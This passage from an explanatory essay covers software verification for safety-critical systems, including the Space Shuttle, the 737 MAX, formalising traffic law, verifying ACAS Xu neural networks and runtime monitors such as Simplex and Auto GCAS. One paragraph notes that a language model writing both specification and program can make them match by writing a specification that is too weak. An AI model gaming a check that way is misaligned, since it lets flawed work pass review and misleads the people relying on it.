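Whenever the Shuttle team found a fault, they removed it, identified its cause, corrected the part of their process that had let it through and searched the rest of the software for similar faults. Such a search might have prevented the deadlock that NASA's Remote Agent suffered in space. NASA also paid for a second, essentially independent program as a backup, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The British flight-planning system had no independent backup of this kind.

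The Shuttle's reputation for perfect software is undeserved, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. Some errors reached flight, and a few nearly destroyed expensive hardware. None caused the loss of a Shuttle, partly because astronauts or mission control could usually intervene. External reviewers also found that the developers' inspections focused too little on abnormal conditions, where edge cases usually occur.

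At the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario, the main expense came from checking the software late. Each reactor had two separate computerised shutdown systems. In the late 1980s the Canadian regulator refused to license the plant until its owner, Ontario Hydro, could show that the programs did what they should. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, one group of engineers wrote the requirements as mathematical tables, another derived tables of the same kind from the code, and a third compared the two. The regulator then allowed the plant to start, but required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software because the existing code would be too hard to maintain. The company had to pay for the late check, the delay and the replacement software.

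| System | Size | Effort or cost | What the work established | Faults found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | 23 to 25 person-years; $362 to about $700 per line | The C code matches its specification | No bugs in the proved code by 2014 |
| Paris line 14 | 86,000 lines | 7 person-months on the hardest proofs, plus all the modelling | The code matches its specification | None by 2006, according to Abrial |
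| Space Shuttle | 420,000 lines | About 275 people; $35 million a year | The software passed intensive reviews and tests | 17 errors in 11 versions |
| Darlington | Two shutdown systems | A retrospective check, a delayed licence and a redesign | The code matches tables of requirements | The regulator judged it too hard to maintain |

These figures are poor guides to the price of a new system. Most are decades old, and US consumer prices have risen by roughly 60% since Green Hills made its estimate. Multiplying a cost per line by the length of a bigger program is even riskier. The blog post on seL4 suggests that verification effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size, so a kernel ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Line 14 shows that a much larger program can avoid this if its designers keep it simple enough for a computer to do most of the proving. Several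 of the figures also come from people with a method or a product to promote, and successful projects are more likely to have their costs published.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The methods used on these projects are good at finding differences between a program and its requirements. They would probably not have prevented the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the plane's software did what Boeing had specified.

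The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was high, they produced extra lift that made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. The certification rules did not allow this lighter feel, so Boeing added MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

In the original design, MCAS acted only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and it moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During test flights in 2016, Boeing found that it also needed MCAS at low speeds, where g-forces are smaller. Engineers removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so without the g-force condition, a single false reading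 could trigger it.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the third most serious of the five categories, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden relying on one sensor, since no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement of the tail without the several alarms that a failed sensor would also set off.

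On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing then reminded airlines how to switch off the motor that moves the tail. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died.

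In the terms of the train door example, the statement about the software, S, was true, and the statement about the world, A, was false. A proof of the MCAS code would have confirmed that it lowered the nose whenever the sensor in use showed a high angle. It would not have checked the assumptions that the reading was right, or that pilots would quickly cope if it was wrong, because those were about the world outside the program.

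The redesigned MCAS compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing also made the two flight control computers check each other, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. The US grounding lasted 20 months, from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

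In January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at $18.6 billion. This consisted of $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and $4 billion for running its factory abnormally slowly. A year later, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge, though it had already set aside most of that money for airlines. Neither amount includes the orders it lost.

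Boeing needed a requirement to compare two sensors that the aircraft already had and a reassessment of how dangerous MCAS was after the limit had quadrupled, not more evaluation of the code. Both would have been very cheap compared with the $18.6 billion, which at $1,000 per line would pay for high-grade evaluation of more than 18 million lines. The 737 MAX is an extreme case, though, and a poor guide to the average cost of a missed requirement. The British flight-planning failure cost less than 1% as much and killed nobody.

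### AI-written proofs

Language models could make proofs much less work to write. The task suits them because a separate program checks every step, so a model's mistakes waste time but cannot get a false proof accepted. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues, tested models on thousands of formal specifications. For each one, the model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded with 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, where the person or model writing the proof has to supply more of the argument. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

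Results on a real system are also encouraging. In 2026 Jianyu Zhang and colleagues reported that a fairly small model, trained for the purpose, could prove just over half of 660 theorems taken from seL4. People had already decided what those theorems should say, which is a large part of the work. In the harder stage of the original proof, Klein and colleagues spent 80% of their effort establishing invariants, facts about the kernel that must always hold. But models are improving so quickly that current ones would probably exceed these success rates.

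If models wrote all the proofs with no human effort, the estimated effort for a new kernel like seL4 would fall from eight person-years to little more than two. Re-verification would also take less effort, which might matter more for a system that changes every few weeks.

Writing the specification is a different problem. *Verina* (2025), a benchmark by Zhe Ye and colleagues, tested language models on writing specifications as well as code and proofs. The best model wrote correct code for about 60% of the tasks, but sound and complete specifications for only about half. The researchers could check those specifications against reference answers, which the designers of a new aircraft do not have.

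A model that writes both the specification and the program can also make them match by writing a specification that is too weak. For example, if it specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, much as a train that never left the depot would satisfy its safety rule. Someone who knows what the program is for has to notice what the specification is missing.

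Automation may also remove some chances for people to notice such things. Heimdahl and colleagues warn that skilled engineers catch problems incidentally while doing other tasks by hand, and that nobody knows much about what happens when tools take over those tasks. Klein describes machine-checked proof as a way to let certifiers concentrate on the specification and the model of the programming language. If proofs took less time and money, more of both would be left for that work. Language models may help by suggesting hazards for people to consider, but no proof checker can determine whether the list of requirements is complete.

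## Can driving on public roads be written down as a specification?

Proving that a car's software is correct requires a specification of how the car should drive. Traffic law is the obvious source, but someone has to define every term in it before a computer can apply it. Legislators wrote the law for human drivers, who can usually work out what a rule means in a situation it does not mention.

### A rule about school buses

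In the United States, drivers who reach a school bus with flashing red lights must stop and wait until the lights go off. Waymo filed a software recall in 2025 because its robotaxis had broken this seemingly simple rule.

Engineers can write the rule in temporal logic, which adds terms for time, such as "always" and "until", to the usual AND, OR and NOT:

G ((flashing AND in zone) → (stopped U NOT flashing))

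G means "always", so the rule applies at every moment of the trip. As in the train's rule, the arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be too. U means "until", so the car stays stopped until the lights stop flashing. The remaining terms are statements that are true or false at each moment. "In zone" means the car is in the stretch of road, just before or beside the bus, where it has to stop.

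Even this short rule can go wrong. A flashing lamp is dark about half the time, so a program that judged "flashing" from a single camera image could let the car go between two flashes. If the lights come on when the car is already beside the bus, the formula requires the car to be stationary at that instant, which is impossible. A car at 30 mph that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, so the rule has to excuse cars that were too close to stop. In standard temporal logic, whatever follows "until" must eventually happen, so if the bus's lights jammed on, a car that waited for ever would still break the rule. A weaker form of "until" removes that requirement, but the car would still need a fallback, such as asking a remote operator for help.

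The real rule also has exceptions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) adds each exception to the left side of the arrow with a NOT in front, so the rule does not apply when the exception does. Many states let drivers continue if the bus is on the other side of a divided road, so the bus rule's left side gains "AND NOT across a divide".

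This placement of the exception doesn't work when an officer waves a car past the bus after the car has stopped. By then the formula already requires the car to stay stopped until the lights go off, so the exception has to go after "until" instead. "Waved on" must also remain true after the officer lowers their arm, or the rule would apply again and stop the car halfway past the bus.

An ambulance coming up behind brings in another rule, which tells drivers to get out of its way. The car may be able to pull over without passing the bus, so the formula has to allow that movement as an alternative to standing still:

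G ((flashing AND in zone AND NOT across a divide) → ((stopped OR making way) U (NOT flashing OR waved on)))

| Term | What someone has to define | What the car has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing | Whether amber warning lights count, and how long a lamp must be dark to be off | The pattern of the lamps over several seconds, in sun or rain |
| In zone | Where the zone begins, and which cars were too close to stop | The distance to the bus |
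| Across a divide | Whether a painted strip counts, or only a kerb or barrier | The type of divide, and which side the bus is on |
| Waved on | Who may wave traffic past, and what cancels the signal | Who is signalling, and to which car |
| Making way | How far the car may move when children are nearby | A siren or lights, and their direction |

As with the train's door circuit, a proof that the program follows this formula would not show that "flashing" is true whenever the lights really are flashing. Making a car with learned components obey such a rule while it drives is another problem.

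### Writing out a traffic code

Esterle and colleagues formalised about a dozen German rules for dual carriageways. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, breakdowns, road signs and poor visibility. Even within this narrow scope, the ban on overtaking on the right had six exceptions, covering three types of lane, built-up areas and two descriptions of dense traffic.

Some terms had no exact meaning. The law requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes. Courts had set a minimum difference of 10 km/h for trucks, and the team applied it to cars because they had no other figure. They found no threshold for dense traffic that an automated car could use, so they counted the vehicles within a certain distance.

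They also found two rules that contradict each other. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way over traffic joining it. But where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others merge in turn, and the code does not make this an exception to the right of way. Human drivers usually agree on who goes first, and when they crash, they often share the blame. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes to find such conflicts by modelling several rules together and checking the combination.

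Esterle and colleagues found errors in their own definitions when they ran their formulas on recorded traffic. If a recorded driver appears to break a rule, either the driver broke the law or the formula misstates it, so a count of human violations is only as reliable as the definitions behind it.

### How much distance is safe?

German law requires drivers to keep far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely "even if it suddenly slows down or stops". Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a precise version of this and other duties. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit another car from behind, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others have not given. They should also be careful where visibility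 is limited, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

To calculate a safe following distance, RSS assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at a rate B. The car behind accelerates at a rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate b. If the rear car's initial speed is v and the front car's is w, the minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

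or zero if the result is negative. The terms with ρ alone or squared give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The two fractions are the braking distances of the rear and front cars.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. This is about two seconds of travel, which many driving instructors also recommend.

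The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32 m |
| The front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 65 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s², for example on a wet road | 59 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 73 m |

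Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds to an unsafe gap as the formula assumes will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the same result for cars travelling in line.

The front car might brake harder than B. If it braked at 10 m/s² in the example, and the rear car did no better than the formula assumes, they would collide at about 6 m/s (14 mph). Mobileye argues that a car that allowed for every possibility could not drive in normal traffic. Planning for an instant stop would require gaps of 65 metres, and a lane of five-metre cars at this speed would carry about 1,000 cars an hour instead of 1,600. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. That is reasonable, but it means the proof does not establish how much risk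 to accept. German law, read literally, seems to require the 65 metres, though it qualifies the duty with the words "as a rule".

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but the car can still be in one that others cause. A car boxed in on a busy motorway cannot stop the vehicles around it from hitting it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this limit as unavoidable. Mobileye's own *Vision Zero* (2019) offers formal guarantees of safety when every road user follows RSS, but on today's roads many will not.

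Esterle and colleagues point out that RSS considers only one other vehicle at a time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it this way so that a car can work out a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obey the strictest. This works only if the rules are chosen carefully. If drivers also had a duty to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

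*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS consists of equations of motion, so no one can derive the logical consequences of its rules from them. The paper adds a logic of obligation and permission, and notes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

The RSS proof also assumes that the car measures gaps and speeds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing systems, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough evidence for a rate of one death in a billion hours. Direct testing would require far more hours. But redundancy helps much less if the systems fail together, and heavy rain or low sun could affect several of them at once.

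### When rules conflict

A rule in temporal logic is either kept or broken, so when two rules conflict, the car cannot satisfy both. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe an alternative they developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook ranks the rules by importance and scores every possible outcome on how badly it breaks each one, with zero for full compliance. One outcome is better than another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a more important rule less badly.

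For example, an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, and the only clear space is across a double line:

| Outcome | Collision (more important) | Crossing the line (less important) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve across the line | 0 | 1 |

The car swerves because avoiding the collision matters more than not crossing the line. In practice, scores can be more detailed than 0 or 1. For example, a speeding rule might count the seconds above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

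The ranking of rules can determine which vehicle a car hits. In one of nuTonomy's tests, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the planning software to avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the software steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the vehicle there more slowly. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the software kept the car in its own lane. The impact would be faster, but the car would not be at fault because the vehicle in that lane was travelling the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after public debate.

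Strict ranking can also produce odd behaviour in minor cases. If keeping a metre away from parked cars ranks above staying in lane, a car will cross the lane marking to gain the last centimetre of clearance. Designers can avoid this by giving the rules equal rank and adding their scores, but they must then decide how to weight each score. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, add that the 2019 proposal does not explain how to select a rulebook for a particular situation, a gap that later work on situation-aware rulebooks addressed.

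The number of rules need not be enormous. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production software used about 15 in a limited operating domain. They estimated that about 200 would cover all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules are few enough to write down, but they form 19,900 pairs that might conflict. Censi and colleagues would organise the rules into about a dozen priority groups.

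### Language models as translators

Translating a whole traffic code by hand is slow, and every change in the law means more work, so researchers have tried using language models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL, a system using GPT-4, translated German and international traffic rules into temporal logic with 73% accuracy.

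In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model got 15 right when it was told to describe the driving scene first, and 12 and 11 with two simpler methods. Twenty rules are too few to establish which method is best, but even the best result had a quarter of them wrong. No method captured the rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.

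Prolog has no built-in terms for time, and the model tended to turn rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans on moving.

In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had four language-model generators translate each entry in the Virginia driving code into temporal logic. All four translations had the same meaning for only 25% of the entries, which average 273 words, compared with 87% for an established set of requirements averaging nine words.

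NeuroSTAR uses these disagreements by converting each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and steps, and computing sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. For the school bus, such a sequence might be "the car stops, an officer waves, the car moves, the lights are still flashing", which would expose the misplaced exception. Language models then judge which formula fits the text of the law and revise the others. The researchers reviewed the final formulas for 106 laws, and 89 met a necessary condition for being correct. At least 16% were therefore wrong, and those that met the condition may still contain other mistakes. Comparing formulas also cannot reveal a misunderstanding that all the generators share.

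A car also has to know which laws apply where it is. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trains a small language model to match each to features of the road and traffic. The model found 95% of the features that applied, but about a quarter of its matches were wrong. When it listed what a car must and must not do in recorded situations, its answers scored 0.73 and 0.77 out of 1 for overlap with the wording of human answers, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best existing methods. Overlap is a crude measure here because leaving out "not" hardly changes the score.

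Jian and colleagues also used their system to monitor 20 automated vehicles from research institutions at a national competition in China. The vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe everyday driving, but they suggest that many systems treat an ambulance as an object to avoid hitting and do not represent its right to go first.

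These experiments used small or fairly old models, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. For now, a person who knows the law still has to check each translation, because there is no program that can confirm a translation is right, as there is for the proofs that language models write.

### What "reasonable" means

Better translation would not remove every difficulty. Zin and colleagues note that drafters use vague phrases such as "reasonable distance" and "due care" to keep the law flexible. GPT-4.1 often translated such phrases into a label like "safe distance" with no number, which is faithful to the law but not something a car can act on. One of the twenty German rules allows drivers to cross a solid line "only in exceptional cases", and even with a perfect translation, someone would still have to decide which cases are exceptional.

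Other rules are already exact, such as a speed limit or a ban on crossing a line. Many more become exact once someone chooses a number, as the German courts did for overtaking trucks and as Mobileye wants regulators to do for braking. Choosing the number takes judgement, but the physical calculations that use it can then be precise.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that specifying safe behaviour in an open world is hard whether or not a car contains learned components. Their example is a car passing a row of parked vehicles, where a pedestrian might step out. With the response time and braking from the earlier example, a car can stop within 10 metres from about 16 mph, and within 5 metres from about 10 mph. Choosing between those speeds means deciding how suddenly a careful driver should expect someone to appear, which may differ between a quiet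 road at midnight and the street outside a school when pupils are leaving.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the duty of care follows social norms that change over time, and that courts clarify it case by case after accidents. A regulator could replace part of the duty with numerical rules, which manufacturers could verify more definitely. But a car could follow every rule and still drive carelessly in a situation the regulator had not considered, so lawmakers have good reason to keep the general duty as well, even though engineers cannot fully specify it in advance.

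## Can a learned component be kept within specified limits?

A car obeys a rule about school buses only if something enforces it. When a neural network controls the car, no line of code contains the rule, because the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training. Engineers can try to prove that the network never breaks the rule, or add a runtime monitor that overrides the network when it is about to. Aviation has a well-studied example of each approach.

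### A table of advice

Airliners carry a computer that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. For ACAS X, the next generation of this system, the FAA's engineers had a computer work out which instructions to give. They supplied a statistical model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each unwanted outcome, very high for a near collision and much lower for a needless alert. The computer worked backwards from the end of an encounter to calculate the expected penalty for every instruction in every combination of positions and speeds. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the resulting table and gives the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

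Nobody could read through so many entries, so in 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues checked them by using a theorem prover to establish when an instruction is certain to prevent a near mid-air collision. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot reacts after five seconds and pulls up at a quarter of g. If the aircraft meet in 20 seconds, they will be about 336 feet apart vertically, which is safe. If they meet in 10 seconds, they will be about 86 feet apart, which is too close.

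Jeannin and colleagues proved general conditions of this kind and compared them with a development version of the table. They found situations in which a pilot could follow the advice and still have a near collision. These counterexamples need not all be mistakes, because a table optimised for average performance can allow a small risk to avoid many needless alerts. But the developers could now examine specific cases that simulation might never have produced.

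ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives advice about turning. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so in 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing it with neural networks trained to imitate it. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same height (nine values). Each network takes in the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and produces a score (lower is better) for each of five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Together, the networks contain about 600,000 numbers, which fit into less than three megabytes.

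The networks only approximate the table, so checking the table provides little evidence of how they behave. They were a research prototype but became the standard test case for proving properties of neural networks.

### What Reluplex proved

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive ("on") or zero otherwise ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to linear equations. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, around 10⁹⁰, so no computer can check them one by one.

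Reluplex, a tool that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most of that work. It treats the network as a set of linear constraints and considers the two states of a neuron separately only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties, including these:

| Situation | What the network must do | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is distant and much slower | Keep the cost of "clear of conflict" below a set limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks; 4 ran out of time |
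| The same | Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst choice | Broken by 35 of 36 networks |
| The other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| The other aircraft is close and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| The aircraft are far apart in height, and the last advice was a weak left turn | Advise "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Broken by the one network tested |

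A proof here covers every combination of inputs in the stated range, which simulation cannot do. Verification also found failures. The trained networks imitated the table well on average, but almost all of them could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst choice when the other aircraft was far away and slow.

### Safe advice and safe encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns one instruction at one moment. Avoiding a collision usually takes several instructions, each of which changes the situation for the next. To prove anything about a whole encounter, engineers have to analyse the network together with a model of how the aircraft respond, which is called closed-loop analysis.

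In 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer proved that some neural networks modelled on ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, would prevent near collisions, provided that the aircraft manoeuvred within certain limits. With looser limits, unsafe encounters became possible.

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the original 45 networks in 2022. They divided the possible situations into small cells, started from the cells in which the aircraft had collided, and worked backwards to find which earlier cells could lead there. Where this suggested a collision was possible, they made the cells smaller until they had either ruled it out or found an example with the real networks. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even though they had made the networks' task easier by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that only flew straight.

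By then, researchers had spent five years proving properties of these networks. The proofs were sound, but as with the train doors, S was true and did not imply R, so the proven properties did not guarantee that the system would serve its purpose.

### What current tools can handle

Most modern tools use branch and bound. Suppose a network has an input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. The network's output is their sum, and the specification requires it to stay below 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a quick estimate gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The tool then splits the range at zero. In each half only one neuron is on, so the output cannot exceed 1, which proves the property. Real tools repeat this estimating and splitting thousands of times.

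Researchers compare their verification tools at an annual contest, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. Three of them settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per query, though some queries had originally taken days or never finished. Commercial software now includes a worked example of checking these networks, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

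The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had more mixed results on other networks:

| Network | Largest size (parameters) | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 1.7 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Classifying small images, vision transformer | 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
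| Classifying small images, conventional network | 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every query about the network with 138 million parameters, but some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. It left more than a third of the queries about a much smaller vision transformer unsettled, partly because the tool's developers had proposed those queries and removed the ones that were easy to verify.

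Which properties the tools can prove matters more than how many. Each input to ACAS Xu is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write a condition such as "if the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left". Nobody can write a comparable condition for "if there is a pedestrian in the picture", because no formula identifies every arrangement of pixels that shows one. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that small changes to a particular picture, such as each pixel becoming slightly lighter or darker, do not change the network's answer. Such a proof does not establish that the original answer was right, or anything about the next picture. Bloomfield and Rushby object that people really need perception to be accurate rather than robust, and that the techniques for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car.

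The taxiing aircraft in the table shows one way to state physical properties for a controller that relies on a camera. Its designers put a second network in front of the controller to generate the picture the camera would take from a given position and heading. The tool can then check the controller's response to every position within a range. However, the proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate, so it does not cover a wet runway at sunset if the network never produces one.

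The tools also make mistakes. In one set of 50 queries in the contest, every property was false and had a well-hidden counterexample, yet one tool reported proofs of 12 of these properties and another reported proofs of 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had proposed the test. Some counterexamples violated a property on one type of computer but not on another because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, as was already done for seL4.

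### A simple controller in reserve

With a runtime monitor, engineers don't need to understand the network. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, before anyone used it with modern neural networks. It has a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple controller that performs less well but can be verified, and a rule for switching between them.

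The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. A command from the complex controller takes effect only if the system would remain in this set even in the worst case. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Engineers need to prove only that the simple controller works from every state in the set and that the switch always happens in time. They don't need to prove anything about the complex controller, which could be a neural network or even a random number generator.

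In 2001, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight computers can fall back from newer control laws to simpler ones based on those of the 747.

### A braking monitor

The simplest version for a car has one job, to stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. If the car is travelling at speed v and can brake at a rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. With the obstacle at a distance d, the car's margin is

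h = d − v²/(2b)

The recoverable set consists of the states where h is at least zero, because the car can still stop from them. This is the same reasoning as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with the car in front already stationary.

To see why the monitor works, suppose the car brakes at a rate u. The distance shrinks at v metres per second, but the stopping distance also shrinks as the car slows. Together they change the margin at a rate of

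v(u/b − 1)

At full braking, u equals b and the rate is zero, so the margin stays constant until the car stops. A car that starts braking fully with three metres of margin stops three metres from the obstacle. If it brakes less hard, the margin shrinks.

In practice, the monitor has to act slightly early because it checks the margin only at intervals. A car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, and the network could accelerate the car at 2 m/s² between checks, the monitor must intervene with about 20.8 metres left.

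This monitor does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function, a method that Aaron Ames and colleagues developed for cars and robots in the 2010s, intervenes more gradually. It lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A margin that obeys this rule can approach zero but never become negative. For the car, the rule works out as a minimum level of braking:

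u ≥ b(1 − αh/v)

With α equal to 1 per second, the car in the example would have to brake like this at 15 m/s:

| Margin | Minimum braking |
|---|---|
| 15 m or more | None |
| 10 m | 2 m/s² |
| 5 m | 4 m/s² |
| 0 m | 6 m/s² |

If the network's command already brakes at least that hard, the monitor passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the rule. A larger α lets the car get closer before it has to brake, so the monitor interferes less with the network, but the eventual braking is more abrupt.

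A suitable h is easy to find for a car approaching a wall. For a drone in gusty wind or a robot with many joints, it can be very hard to find an h for which some permitted command always satisfies the rule. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to serve as h and then tried to verify them. In the VNN-COMP results, α,β-CROWN proved 6 of 12 such networks correct and found counterexamples to the other 6. The verified networks had at most a few thousand parameters and described systems with two to six variables. This is still a promising use of verification, because a small verified monitor can constrain a much larger component.

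### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind since 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a tight turn. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and hands control back to the pilot.

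It has the same structure as Simplex, but it guards a human pilot. The pilot is the complex controller, the pull-up is the simple one, and the predicted path determines when control switches.

Its designers were as concerned about unnecessary interventions as about missed ones. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to prevent collisions. A sudden pull-up during a low-level attack or in close formation could cause an accident, and pilots who found the system a nuisance would turn it off. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, about a second and a half before recovery becomes impossible.

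By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving about a dozen aircraft and their pilots. In 2016, it recovered an aircraft that was diving faster than the speed of sound while its student pilot was unconscious. The count does not come from a controlled experiment, but that aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

The system does not protect against obstacles missing from its map, which contains terrain but not every mast or cable. It also needs accurate navigation data, and the aircraft must be flying fast enough to complete the pull-up. Pilots can override the system or switch it off.

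### What developers monitor

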